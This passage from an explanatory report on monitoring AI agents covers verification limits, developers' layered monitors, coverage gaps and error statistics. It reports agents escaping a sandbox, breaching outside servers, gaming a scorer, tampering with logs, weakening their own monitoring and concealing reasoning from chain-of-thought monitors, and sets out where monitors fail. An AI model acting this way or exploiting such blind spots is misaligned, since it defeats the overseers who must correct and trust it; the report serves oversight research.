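With an error of one in a thousand per step, the formula gives a minimum probability of 95 percent for a task of 50 steps but only 37 percent for one of 1,000. The actual probability may be higher, but long tasks clearly need a very accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This is plausible, but people might still be unable to read or audit that model. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

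Two years later, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a language-model agent's whole task. The runtime guarantees in their review cover single steps or short stretches of a task. So far, then, the approach works where engineers can describe the relevant part of the world completely, as they can for a bank transfer.

### Rules that compare several runs

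A gate or monitor can check what the agent did, but some rules depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the paying agent also negotiates prices, and the company forbids it to let one supplier's confidential price influence what it tells another. The agent writes to a supplier called Birch that the company can pay at most 90 euros per unit. If the agent would have written 90 whatever Birch's rival charged, it has kept the rival's price secret, but if it would have written 95 had the rival charged 95, it has leaked that price. The email is the same in both cases, so a monitor can't tell from it whether the agent broke the rule.

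Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such rules hyperproperties. While an ordinary property is a set of acceptable trajectories, a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of trajectories, so an overseer has to consider several possible runs together. Pérez-Acle uses a simple version for a program p with a secret that is either 0 or 1:

Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1)

The rule requires everything the program publishes to be the same for both secrets. For programs that may run forever, no general procedure can confirm either that a program keeps this rule or that it breaks it. If one run has published a number and the other has published nothing, the second may be slower and still publish the same number later.

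Testing is easier when runs finish. The company could run two copies of the agent in a sandbox, changing only the rival's price, and compare the emails. If the agent always gave the same output for the same input, any difference between the emails would prove a leak. A language model's output usually varies by chance, so the company would need many runs at each price and would get an estimate instead of a proof.

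A stricter, safer rule denies the agent that writes to Birch any access to the rival's price, directly or through another agent, so the price can't influence the email. A gate can enforce this rule by checking one file request at a time. But the rule also prevents legitimate uses of the price, such as checking whether Birch's offer is competitive.

### Reasons and distant effects

The company's third rule, never to favour a supplier for an improper reason, is partly a rule of this kind. An auditor could swap two suppliers' names in a sandbox and see whether the order of payment changes. A change would be good evidence that the names affected the order, but not that the reason was improper, since the agent might have learned from past invoices that one of the suppliers delivers late.

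The payment log doesn't record why the agent made a payment, and the agent's chain of thought is only partial evidence of the reason. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a rule that an AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful. To verify that the AI follows this rule, an overseer would need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box model.

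Effects outside the company's systems are just as hard to check. Suppose the agent pays a small supplier on the last permitted day, the supplier cannot pay its staff, and it closes a month later. The agent's trajectory doesn't include the closure. An overseer trying to prevent it would need a world model that includes the supplier's finances, and would still have to judge whether the payment's timing caused the closure or only came before it.

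The usual solution is to replace the rule with one that refers only to recorded facts. The company could require the agent to pay invoices in order of due date, which a gate can enforce. This removes most opportunities for favouritism, but it also stops the agent from changing the order for good reasons, such as a discount for early payment. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that an agent fulfils by doing something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. The company could require a written reason before each early payment. This would help an auditor, but it would prove only that the agent gave a reason, not that the reason was the real one.

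### Harm from acceptable steps

A monitor may miss harm if no single action looks wrong, even when the log contains everything relevant. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model that worked on tasks for very long periods got round a safeguard during internal use. Each step could look acceptable, but nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI concluded that overseers also have to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" It paused the model and added a monitor that reads whole trajectories.

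This limit differs from Rice's theorem, because a gate with a memory, like the payment gate, can stop a harmful sequence that somebody has described beforehand. However, an agent with ten permitted actions can produce 10²⁰ different 20-step sequences, too many for anyone to review. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can look for signs of a bad outcome without a list of bad sequences. But it has to interpret what it reads, so it can be wrong, and its detection rate is an estimate.

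The harmful pattern may also be spread across several agents. Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in a breach in July 2026, and that none looked suspicious individually. A monitor that read each trajectory separately could have missed the breach. Arora added that when agents from different companies negotiate or exchange data, no single company may be able to see the whole chain of activity. For example, if a supplier's agent sent the invoices, the paying agent's company would see them but not how the supplier's agent had arrived at them.

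### Does an overseer need to be as complex as the agent?

W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, proposed a general limit on control in 1956, which he called the law of requisite variety. A regulator faces r possible disturbances and has c possible responses. Ashby assumed that no single response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. The number of different outcomes is then at least

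r / c

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator with three responses to 12 kinds of disturbance, for example, will leave at least four different outcomes, however well it chooses. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator needs 12 responses.

Two arguments bear on whether an overseer must be as sophisticated as the agent to control it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always correctly predicts the behaviour of programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits or more itself.

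None of this applies to the payment gate, because refusal violates Ashby's assumption. An agent can attempt an excessive payment in endless ways, but refusing it always keeps the money in the account. A page of code can therefore enforce a limit on a very capable agent. The gate also avoids Gumbau Mezquita's regress, because it doesn't have to audit everything the agent does.

Ashby's law applies when the overseer has to keep the work going. Suppose invoices arrive with a wrong quantity, a missing order number, an unfamiliar currency or a disputed delivery. Refusing them all protects the money but leaves valid invoices unpaid. To pay each one correctly, somebody has to respond differently to each problem. A simple overseer can therefore be enough to prevent a specified harm, but it can't take over the agent's job when something goes wrong.

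### A boundary nobody wrote down

All the mechanisms so far assume that somebody has stated the rule. Suppose the paying agent receives an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent updates the record and pays a valid invoice of 3,200 euros into the new account, which belongs to a fraudster. A monitor that checked the company's three rules perfectly would flag nothing, because the payment is below the limit, the invoice was due and the agent favoured nobody.

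Arora calls the point at which an agent exceeds its authority the "delegated-autonomy boundary". Many organisations deploy agents without specifying this boundary, he said, so their monitors compare activity with a vague idea of good behaviour. The boundary can also move unnoticed. An agent gains access to one tool after another and eventually does far more than anyone approved, without any single step looking like an incident.

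Arora suggests treating it as a warning sign when an agent is denied access and then tries another way. He was commenting on an OpenAI agent that did this while collecting public data on medical spending. The pattern deserves attention, but it can also be useful behaviour. In the evacuation experiment by Kekatos and colleagues, the planner usually found a lawful route after a refusal, as its designers wanted. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor needs a statement of which other routes the agent may use.

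Written instructions can also conflict. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one test only to an internal chat channel, but the test's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the test's instructions and got past restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI had stated the boundary, but the model also needed a rule for which instruction took priority.

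No company can foresee every case, for the same reasons that nobody writes a complete contract. But it can decide in advance what happens in those it misses. If the gate permits only listed actions, an unlisted change to a supplier's bank account has to wait until a person has phoned the supplier. If the gate blocks only listed actions, the change goes through. The first arrangement causes more delays and needs someone available to answer questions. Each answer can become a new rule, but the company can't tell from its list how many cases are still missing.

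## How do AI developers monitor their agents, and what have they caught?

A monitor that interprets what it reads may detect misconduct that no written rule describes. For example, it might flag the payment to the fraudster because the supplier's bank details changed just beforehand. Most of the public evidence on such monitors comes from AI developers, who use agents internally for work such as writing code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from these internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

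Developers mainly watch for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what they intend, such as deceiving a user, acting without authorisation or manipulating an evaluation. OpenAI published a detailed account of its monitoring on 29 October 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article in Spanish, describes the system as four layers of software, with people at the end.

### Four layers of software, then people

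The first layer consists of activation probes. A language model computes its output through long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small program that looks for worrying patterns in them. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but causes more false alarms. OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible, because the next layer can dismiss the false alarms.

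OpenAI is still testing whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends a random 5 percent of the activity they did not flag to the next layer, which can catch some of the cases they miss. OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate roughly how much the probes miss. If the next layer found three real cases in the sample, the best guess would be about 60 in all the unflagged activity, with a wide margin of error.

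OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer for reinforcement learning of its most capable models and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

The second layer is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, so it can check whether a user permitted an unusual step. For frontier training and internal Codex use, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room for new text. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart, which would limit how much an agent can do before a review, even if a single turn lasts for hours.

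If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one kind of investigator to look for security incidents that may require someone to intervene, such as an escape from a sandbox, and another to look for behaviour that alignment researchers would want to study. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company also tracks misalignment flags from one training step to the next to help decide whether to continue or modify the training.

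For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records, which do not come from the agent, before it decides whether to alert a person.

If the paying company had such a system, a probe might flag the fraudulent payment, and the reviewer might notice that the bank details had changed an hour earlier. The investigator would search for a record of a phone call to the supplier and find none. The bank's records would then confirm where the money went.

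The order of the layers keeps the cost down. Suppose a probe costs almost nothing, a review costs 20 cents and an investigation costs 5 euros. If the probes send on 10 percent of trajectories and the reviewer sends on 1 percent of those, the average cost per trajectory is

0.1 × €0.20 + 0.1 × 0.01 × €5 = €0.025

Reviewing every trajectory would cost eight times as much, not counting investigations. But a real case reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. If the probes, the reviewer and the investigator each pass on 90 percent of the real cases they receive, about 73 percent reach a person.

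In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It estimated that monitoring its agents takes computing power equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored," as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model, so monitoring adds about 20 units for every 100 used to run the agents. The share varies between workloads, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, and may have changed since August.

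### Alerts and coverage

OpenAI's highest-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. False alarms are too common for the company to send alerts around the clock for all activity, so only alerts about frontier training go out at any hour. Alerts about most other activity go out during working hours. The monitors still review internal Codex use, but alerts for it are switched off.

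In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If a team could not establish within that time that a serious warning was false, it was supposed to pause the activity, Outlook Business reported. In October the company was still working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Without that safeguard, the activity may continue after an alert until an employee is available to respond.

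A monitor's coverage is the share of an agent's activity that it receives. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the company says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described coverage of "most internal and external deployment settings," including all internal deployments that use tools.

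Customers get a more limited version, which monitors tool use by models that exceed OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk and can pause a conversation. Business customers can receive the alerts, but OpenAI does not routinely pass cases to its own human reviewers. The monitoring covers only one of the interfaces that customers use to connect their software to the models. The monitor may have less context where OpenAI has promised not to retain a customer's data. If the paying agent ran on one of these models, the company would therefore need somebody of its own to receive the alerts, and would need to check that OpenAI monitors its connection.

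### What the monitors caught

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, using a system that ran on GPT-5.4. The system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, and less than 0.1 percent of activity fell outside its coverage, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. It raised no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 at moderate severity, or fewer than one for every 10,000 trajectories.

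An alert rate can differ from the rate of misconduct, because some alerts are false and some misconduct causes no alert. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in real use. Its latest monitor had a perfect score in tests where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but a test includes only the kinds of sabotage its designers thought of. OpenAI also said the system had found cases that "likely would have gone unnoticed." This is good evidence that the monitor was useful, but it doesn't show how many cases the monitor missed.

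The most serious incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a research model that it used only internally, with no misalignment monitor running. Agents running on the model escaped the environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

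METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes spent days working out how to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheating. They also tried to tamper with logs. There was plenty for a monitor to notice, but monitoring did not cover this activity, so the monitor's detection rate (the share of real misconduct it flags among what it receives) made no difference.

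To test its expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. That lead is long enough to matter, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying this incident, so the replay was probably an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

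A replay also doesn't show how people would respond to an alert. The July incident began in an evaluation. Under the rules OpenAI described in October, only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night. An alert raised on a Friday evening could go unanswered for more than 30 hours.

OpenAI had earlier run a similar test of the monitor it added for its long-running model. It put the model back into a small set of environments where it had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. Part of the difference may be chance, because the model was acting afresh and did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

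The best evidence for the expanded system comes from September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the containment.

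However, this was a favourable case for a monitor, because frontier training has the fullest coverage and round-the-clock alerts, and an internet connection is a definite event that can be confirmed in network logs. An agent that favours a supplier for a bad reason leaves no such trace. In October, OpenAI disclosed that coding agents had twice weakened the monitoring itself during ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) notes that neither case received the highest severity rating or triggered an automatic stop.

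### Coverage measured by outsiders

In March, OpenAI reported very high monitoring coverage for its coding agents. METR and Redwood Research examined the system that summer and estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was even eligible for monitoring, CNA reported. The two figures may be consistent, because the later one covered agent traffic more broadly, but a reader who saw only the first could easily have thought that almost nothing escaped the monitors.

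Eligible activity can also go unreviewed. The reviewers found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI should have monitored may have gone without review between May and July. If misconduct is equally common inside and outside the monitor's reach, the share it catches is

coverage × detection rate

If a monitor covers 75 to 94 percent of activity and detects 90 percent of the misconduct there, it catches about 68 to 85 percent of all misconduct, assuming misconduct is equally frequent in monitored and unmonitored activity. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt that assumption, since the misconduct was concentrated in evaluations that nobody was monitoring.

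The reviewers also found several faults that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them and is still repairing one. The reviewers examined the system as it stood on 21 July, before the main expansion, and had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The 75 to 94 percent estimate therefore applies to the older system, and no outside estimate is available for the new one.

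### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic relies more on reviewing work after it is done. Its August 2026 risk report, with data up to 15 July, describes an automated system that reads transcripts of completed internal use, according to Diario TI's (2026) comparison of the three developers. The monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor.

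Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where it can be monitored, but it gives no percentage. For some traffic, the only review is a random sample of one item in 500, which will usually miss a single serious incident. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI's 5 percent sample, by contrast, comes from activity that the probes have already screened.

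Slow review can also leave an incident undiscovered for a long time. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to a report in The Hacker News cited by Diario TI. That is far longer than OpenAI's 15 minutes in September, but each figure describes a single case, and the cases were very different. METR's October assessment is stronger evidence because it is more general. METR found that human review at Anthropic lagged by days and that some areas had reduced coverage. It concluded that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards. If that is right, the same monitoring would offer less protection with more capable models.

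Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 that treats its own agents as possible insider threats. The roadmap borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and proposes measuring a monitoring system's coverage, its ability to detect misconduct and its response time. Separate figures for each would be useful because a good result on one can hide a bad result on another. In July, for example, OpenAI's monitors worked but did not cover the evaluation that went wrong.

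DeepMind reports that a prototype reviewed about one million tasks by coding agents after the fact and became the basis for a live monitor of Gemini Spark, a Google agent. Most of the flagged events reflected misunderstandings or excessive eagerness to finish the task, with no sign of hostile intent. An overeager agent can still do damage. If the paying agent skipped the call to the supplier so that it could clear its queue by Friday, the fraudster would get the money.

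A DeepMind vice-president told Fortune that part of the plan was already in operation, but the company has not said which part. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's monitoring comparable to METR's work on the other two companies.

### Strong agents and weak monitors

Anthropic's use of weaker models as monitors raises the question of how strong a monitor has to be. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested this by giving agents a main task and a secret side task. Main tasks ranged from looking up an Austrian election result to completing a machine-learning exercise. Side tasks included copying a line of text into a file and installing software with a known vulnerability. The monitor received the main task and a transcript of the agent's work, but not the side task's instructions, and gave a probability that the agent was doing something other than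 its assigned work.

METR set the threshold for each pair of monitor and agent so that the monitor flagged 5 percent of the runs in which the agent had only the main task. Fixing this false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable activity that a monitor wrongly flags, makes the comparison fair, because a monitor could otherwise catch every agent by flagging everything. METR then counted the runs in which the agent completed the side task without being flagged.

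Agents went uncaught more often when they were stronger or the monitor was weaker. METR measured strength by time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. When monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's predicted fairly well how often the agent went uncaught. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that such results can help developers decide which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply they can run them.

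The weakest monitors sometimes missed the misconduct. Others described it accurately but labelled it harmless. One GPT-4o monitor reported that an agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding security weaknesses, but classified this as a plausible way to do the main task. A monitor for the paying agent could make the same mistake by detecting the new bank details but classifying them as routine administration.

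METR's results are preliminary. The study used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and the agents had no special training in hiding what they did. Most acted quite suspiciously, so agents that concealed their work more skilfully might evade detection more often. Some transcripts were too long for the older monitors to read, and METR counted these as unflagged. This affected 23 percent of the runs given to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of its poor performance came from this length limit rather than from errors in classifying transcripts.

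OpenAI's own tests are consistent with this. Monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those using two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol, which explains part of the advantage. It published no detection rates with these results.

Using the strongest available model as the monitor is expensive, and a monitor from the same family as the agent may share its blind spots. If the model had hidden goals, a second copy might even help to conceal them. A company could use several different models, at a higher price, or let a weak monitor reason for longer. The paper *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning improves a weak monitor's oversight of a strong agent, and that oversight improves faster with longer reasoning when the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought.

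### The chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought can reveal a reason that the action doesn't. Suppose the agent pays a valid invoice from Birch ahead of several older ones. If the agent wrote beforehand that Birch's emails were friendlier than the others, a monitor that read this could flag a breach of the rule against favouritism.

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how easily monitors can detect an agent's misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that this depends on the monitor as well as the agent. A capable monitor can make sense of vague reasoning, and a simple one may be enough if the agent states its intentions openly. The agent's written reasoning only has to contain enough for a reader to detect the misconduct, not a full account of the agent's thinking.

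*Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change the agent's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify how the agent reached its answer. In the third, it has to recognise a property of the result, such as whether the agent completed a secret task. The company could run the first kind of test by telling its agent that Birch's director is a friend of the accountant. If this changed the order of payment, a good monitor should be able to find the reason in the agent's text.

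Across these tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The paper also finds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model. The smaller model needs more computing power, but a company that values oversight may find that worthwhile.

In METR's experiment, monitors caught more of the agents' successful side tasks when they could read the agents' reasoning. For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, the rate rose from 52 to 80 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose only from 72 to 78 percent, perhaps because METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's. These are corrected figures from July 2026; METR had originally published a much larger gain for GPT-5. The rates are averages over all the monitors in the experiment,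 including very weak ones, so the best monitors may have done better.

But reading the chain of thought can also make a monitor worse. In an incident involving Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, METR reported that a monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not, according to Diario TI. The monitor probably accepted reasoning that presented the actions as justified. In METR's own experiment, by contrast, the agents had a secret task and often discussed it openly. The chain of thought therefore seems to help most when it shows that the agent is knowingly breaking a rule, and it may do harm when it presents a forbidden action as acceptable. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would guard against both missing an admission and accepting a bad justification, but it would cost more.

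An agent may also leave its real reasons out of its chain of thought. In October, OpenAI reported that its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, had gained more control over what they reveal there, which could make it easier to omit those reasons. To avoid encouraging such omissions, OpenAI does not lower a model's reward when a monitor flags its training run.

The decline seems to have continued. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, says the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He concedes that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

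His forecast may be too pessimistic about admissions. If the paying agent writes that it is favouring Birch, that is still good evidence, even if the agent could have hidden it well. Innocent-looking reasoning is now weaker evidence of innocence, so the company should not clear a suspicious payment just because the agent gave a sensible reason for it. The company can also check the bank's record of the account and ask the supplier, since the agent writes neither the record nor the supplier's reply.

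## What do a monitor's error rates mean for rare, serious misconduct?

A monitor can be right about nearly everything it reads and still produce almost nothing but false alarms, if the misconduct it looks for is rare enough. Suppose the developer of the paying agent runs a million trajectories for its customers, and ten of them are seriously bad, for instance because the agent knowingly paid a fraudster. The monitor has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. On average it flags

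10 × 0.95 = 9.5 bad trajectories

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 acceptable trajectories

Fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. In general, if a share p of all trajectories is bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is this small, a better detection rate hardly changes the result. Even perfect detection would add, on average, only half a real alert, compared with 10,000 false ones. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 acceptable trajectories.

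A second monitor that checks only the flagged trajectories can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms about 9 of the 9.5 real alerts and only 100 of the 10,000 false ones. About one alert in 12 is then real, and a person could read all 109. The two monitors together detect 90 percent of the misconduct, slightly less than the first alone. If the second monitor instead repeated 30 percent of the first one's false alarms, 3,000 would remain, and the nine real cases would be hard to find among them.

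Computer security teams already face this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that these teams' analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. Anthropic cut the extra computation required by its filters for forbidden outputs from 23 percent to about 1 percent by running a check that uses little computation before one that uses more.

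### Reviewing a sample

Incomplete coverage further reduces the number of real alerts. With 80 percent coverage, the monitor in the example would flag 7.6 of the ten bad trajectories instead of 9.5, if misconduct is as common in the trajectories it doesn't cover as in those it does. An overseer who reviews a random sample of all trajectories doesn't have to make this assumption, because chance alone decides which ones are reviewed.

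But a small sample will usually miss a rare event. If a company reviews a random 5 percent of trajectories and its reviewers never make a mistake, the chance of catching at least one of k bad trajectories is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

A random 5 percent sample has a 5 percent chance of including a single bad trajectory and a 40 percent chance of including at least one of ten. The chance passes one half at 14 bad trajectories and reaches 95 percent at 59. With a sample of one in 500, like the one Anthropic uses for some of its traffic, an even chance requires about 350. Sampling therefore works well for finding repeated misconduct but is likely to miss a disaster that happens only once.

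Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes work. Suppose payments to recently changed bank accounts make up 2 percent of the paying agent's transfers but half of its payments to fraudsters. Reviewing all the payments to changed accounts would catch half the fraud, while a random sample of the same size would catch about 2 percent of it. The company should still review a small random sample of the remaining payments, because otherwise it might never learn if it had misjudged where the risk lies.

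### A clean record

Now suppose that the developer reviews n trajectories and finds no serious misconduct at all. The rate of misconduct may still be above zero. If each trajectory is independently bad with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty, so 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound. After ten million clean trajectories, the bound is three in ten million. The developer therefore cannot exclude 30 serious events in the next hundred million.

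The bound assumes that somebody would have noticed every bad trajectory. If coverage and detection together catch 76 percent of them, as in the example above, the bound rises to about 39 events. If the developer had reviewed only a 5 percent sample of the ten million, it would be 600. Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors working at OpenAI, plans to examine both whether models have attempted to subvert oversight during internal use and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Finding no attempts would be weak evidence that none occurred unless that reasoning would be detectable.

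The same rule applies to the monitor's detection rate. Real cases are too few to measure it, so developers also use staged ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents and simulated attacks among its tests. A monitor that catches all 60 staged cases in a test could still miss 5 percent of such cases, and a larger share of real ones if those are harder to recognise.

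The trajectories also have to be independent, and copies of one agent often are not. Suppose ten million trajectories come in batches of 1,000 that share software, suppliers and incoming emails, so that whatever makes one trajectory go wrong makes its whole batch go wrong. The developer then has only 10,000 independent trials. It still cannot exclude 30 events in the next hundred million trajectories, but each event is now a batch of 1,000 bad trajectories. OpenAI's breach in July 2026 was an event of this kind, since about 700 agents took part in it.

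### What engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Two 1993 papers argue that testing alone cannot show that complex software is reliable enough for such uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take, on average, more than a million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

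Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect next. An observer with no prior opinion watches a system run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has only a failure-free test to go on should give the system an even chance of lasting as long again. If the observer counts trajectories instead of hours, ten million clean ones give only a one in 11 chance that the next hundred million will all be clean. Stronger confidence has to come from something other than the test. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system meets that target.

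A developer's good history adds less than one might hope. If its last n products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will do so at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten safe releases in a row would leave a 1-in-12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe, even if all the releases were comparable.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. The faults that show up often are fixed first, and the rest take longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount.

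AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once on simulated work. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. The paying agent is closer to that case than a flight computer is. However, Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it. For an agent, that means judging whether millions of payments were proper, and the simulated invoices also have to resemble real ones. These requirements are probably bigger obstacles than machine time.

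### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Engineers hoped to escape these limits by combining several imperfect programs. Butler and Finelli analyze a system in which three separately written versions of a program vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. The system appears very reliable without very long testing only because the failures are assumed to be independent.

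John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Two monitors can miss the same misconduct more often than their separate error rates suggest, because some cases are hard for both to recognise. Suppose each monitor catches the nine tenths of misconduct that is easy to recognise but misses half of the remaining tenth, which is subtle. Each then misses 5 percent overall. An operator who assumed the monitors' errors were independent would expect both to miss the same case 0.25 percent of the time. But even if their errors are independent within the subtle cases, both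 miss a quarter of those cases, which is 2.5 percent of all misconduct, or ten times as much.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models share their mistakes. Simple agreement would be misleading, since two models that are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions agree on 82 percent of them by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore used

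κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for independent models and has a maximum of 1. They had nine models judge the answers that 39 models gave to difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and this remained true after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a more accurate Llama model only 67 percent.

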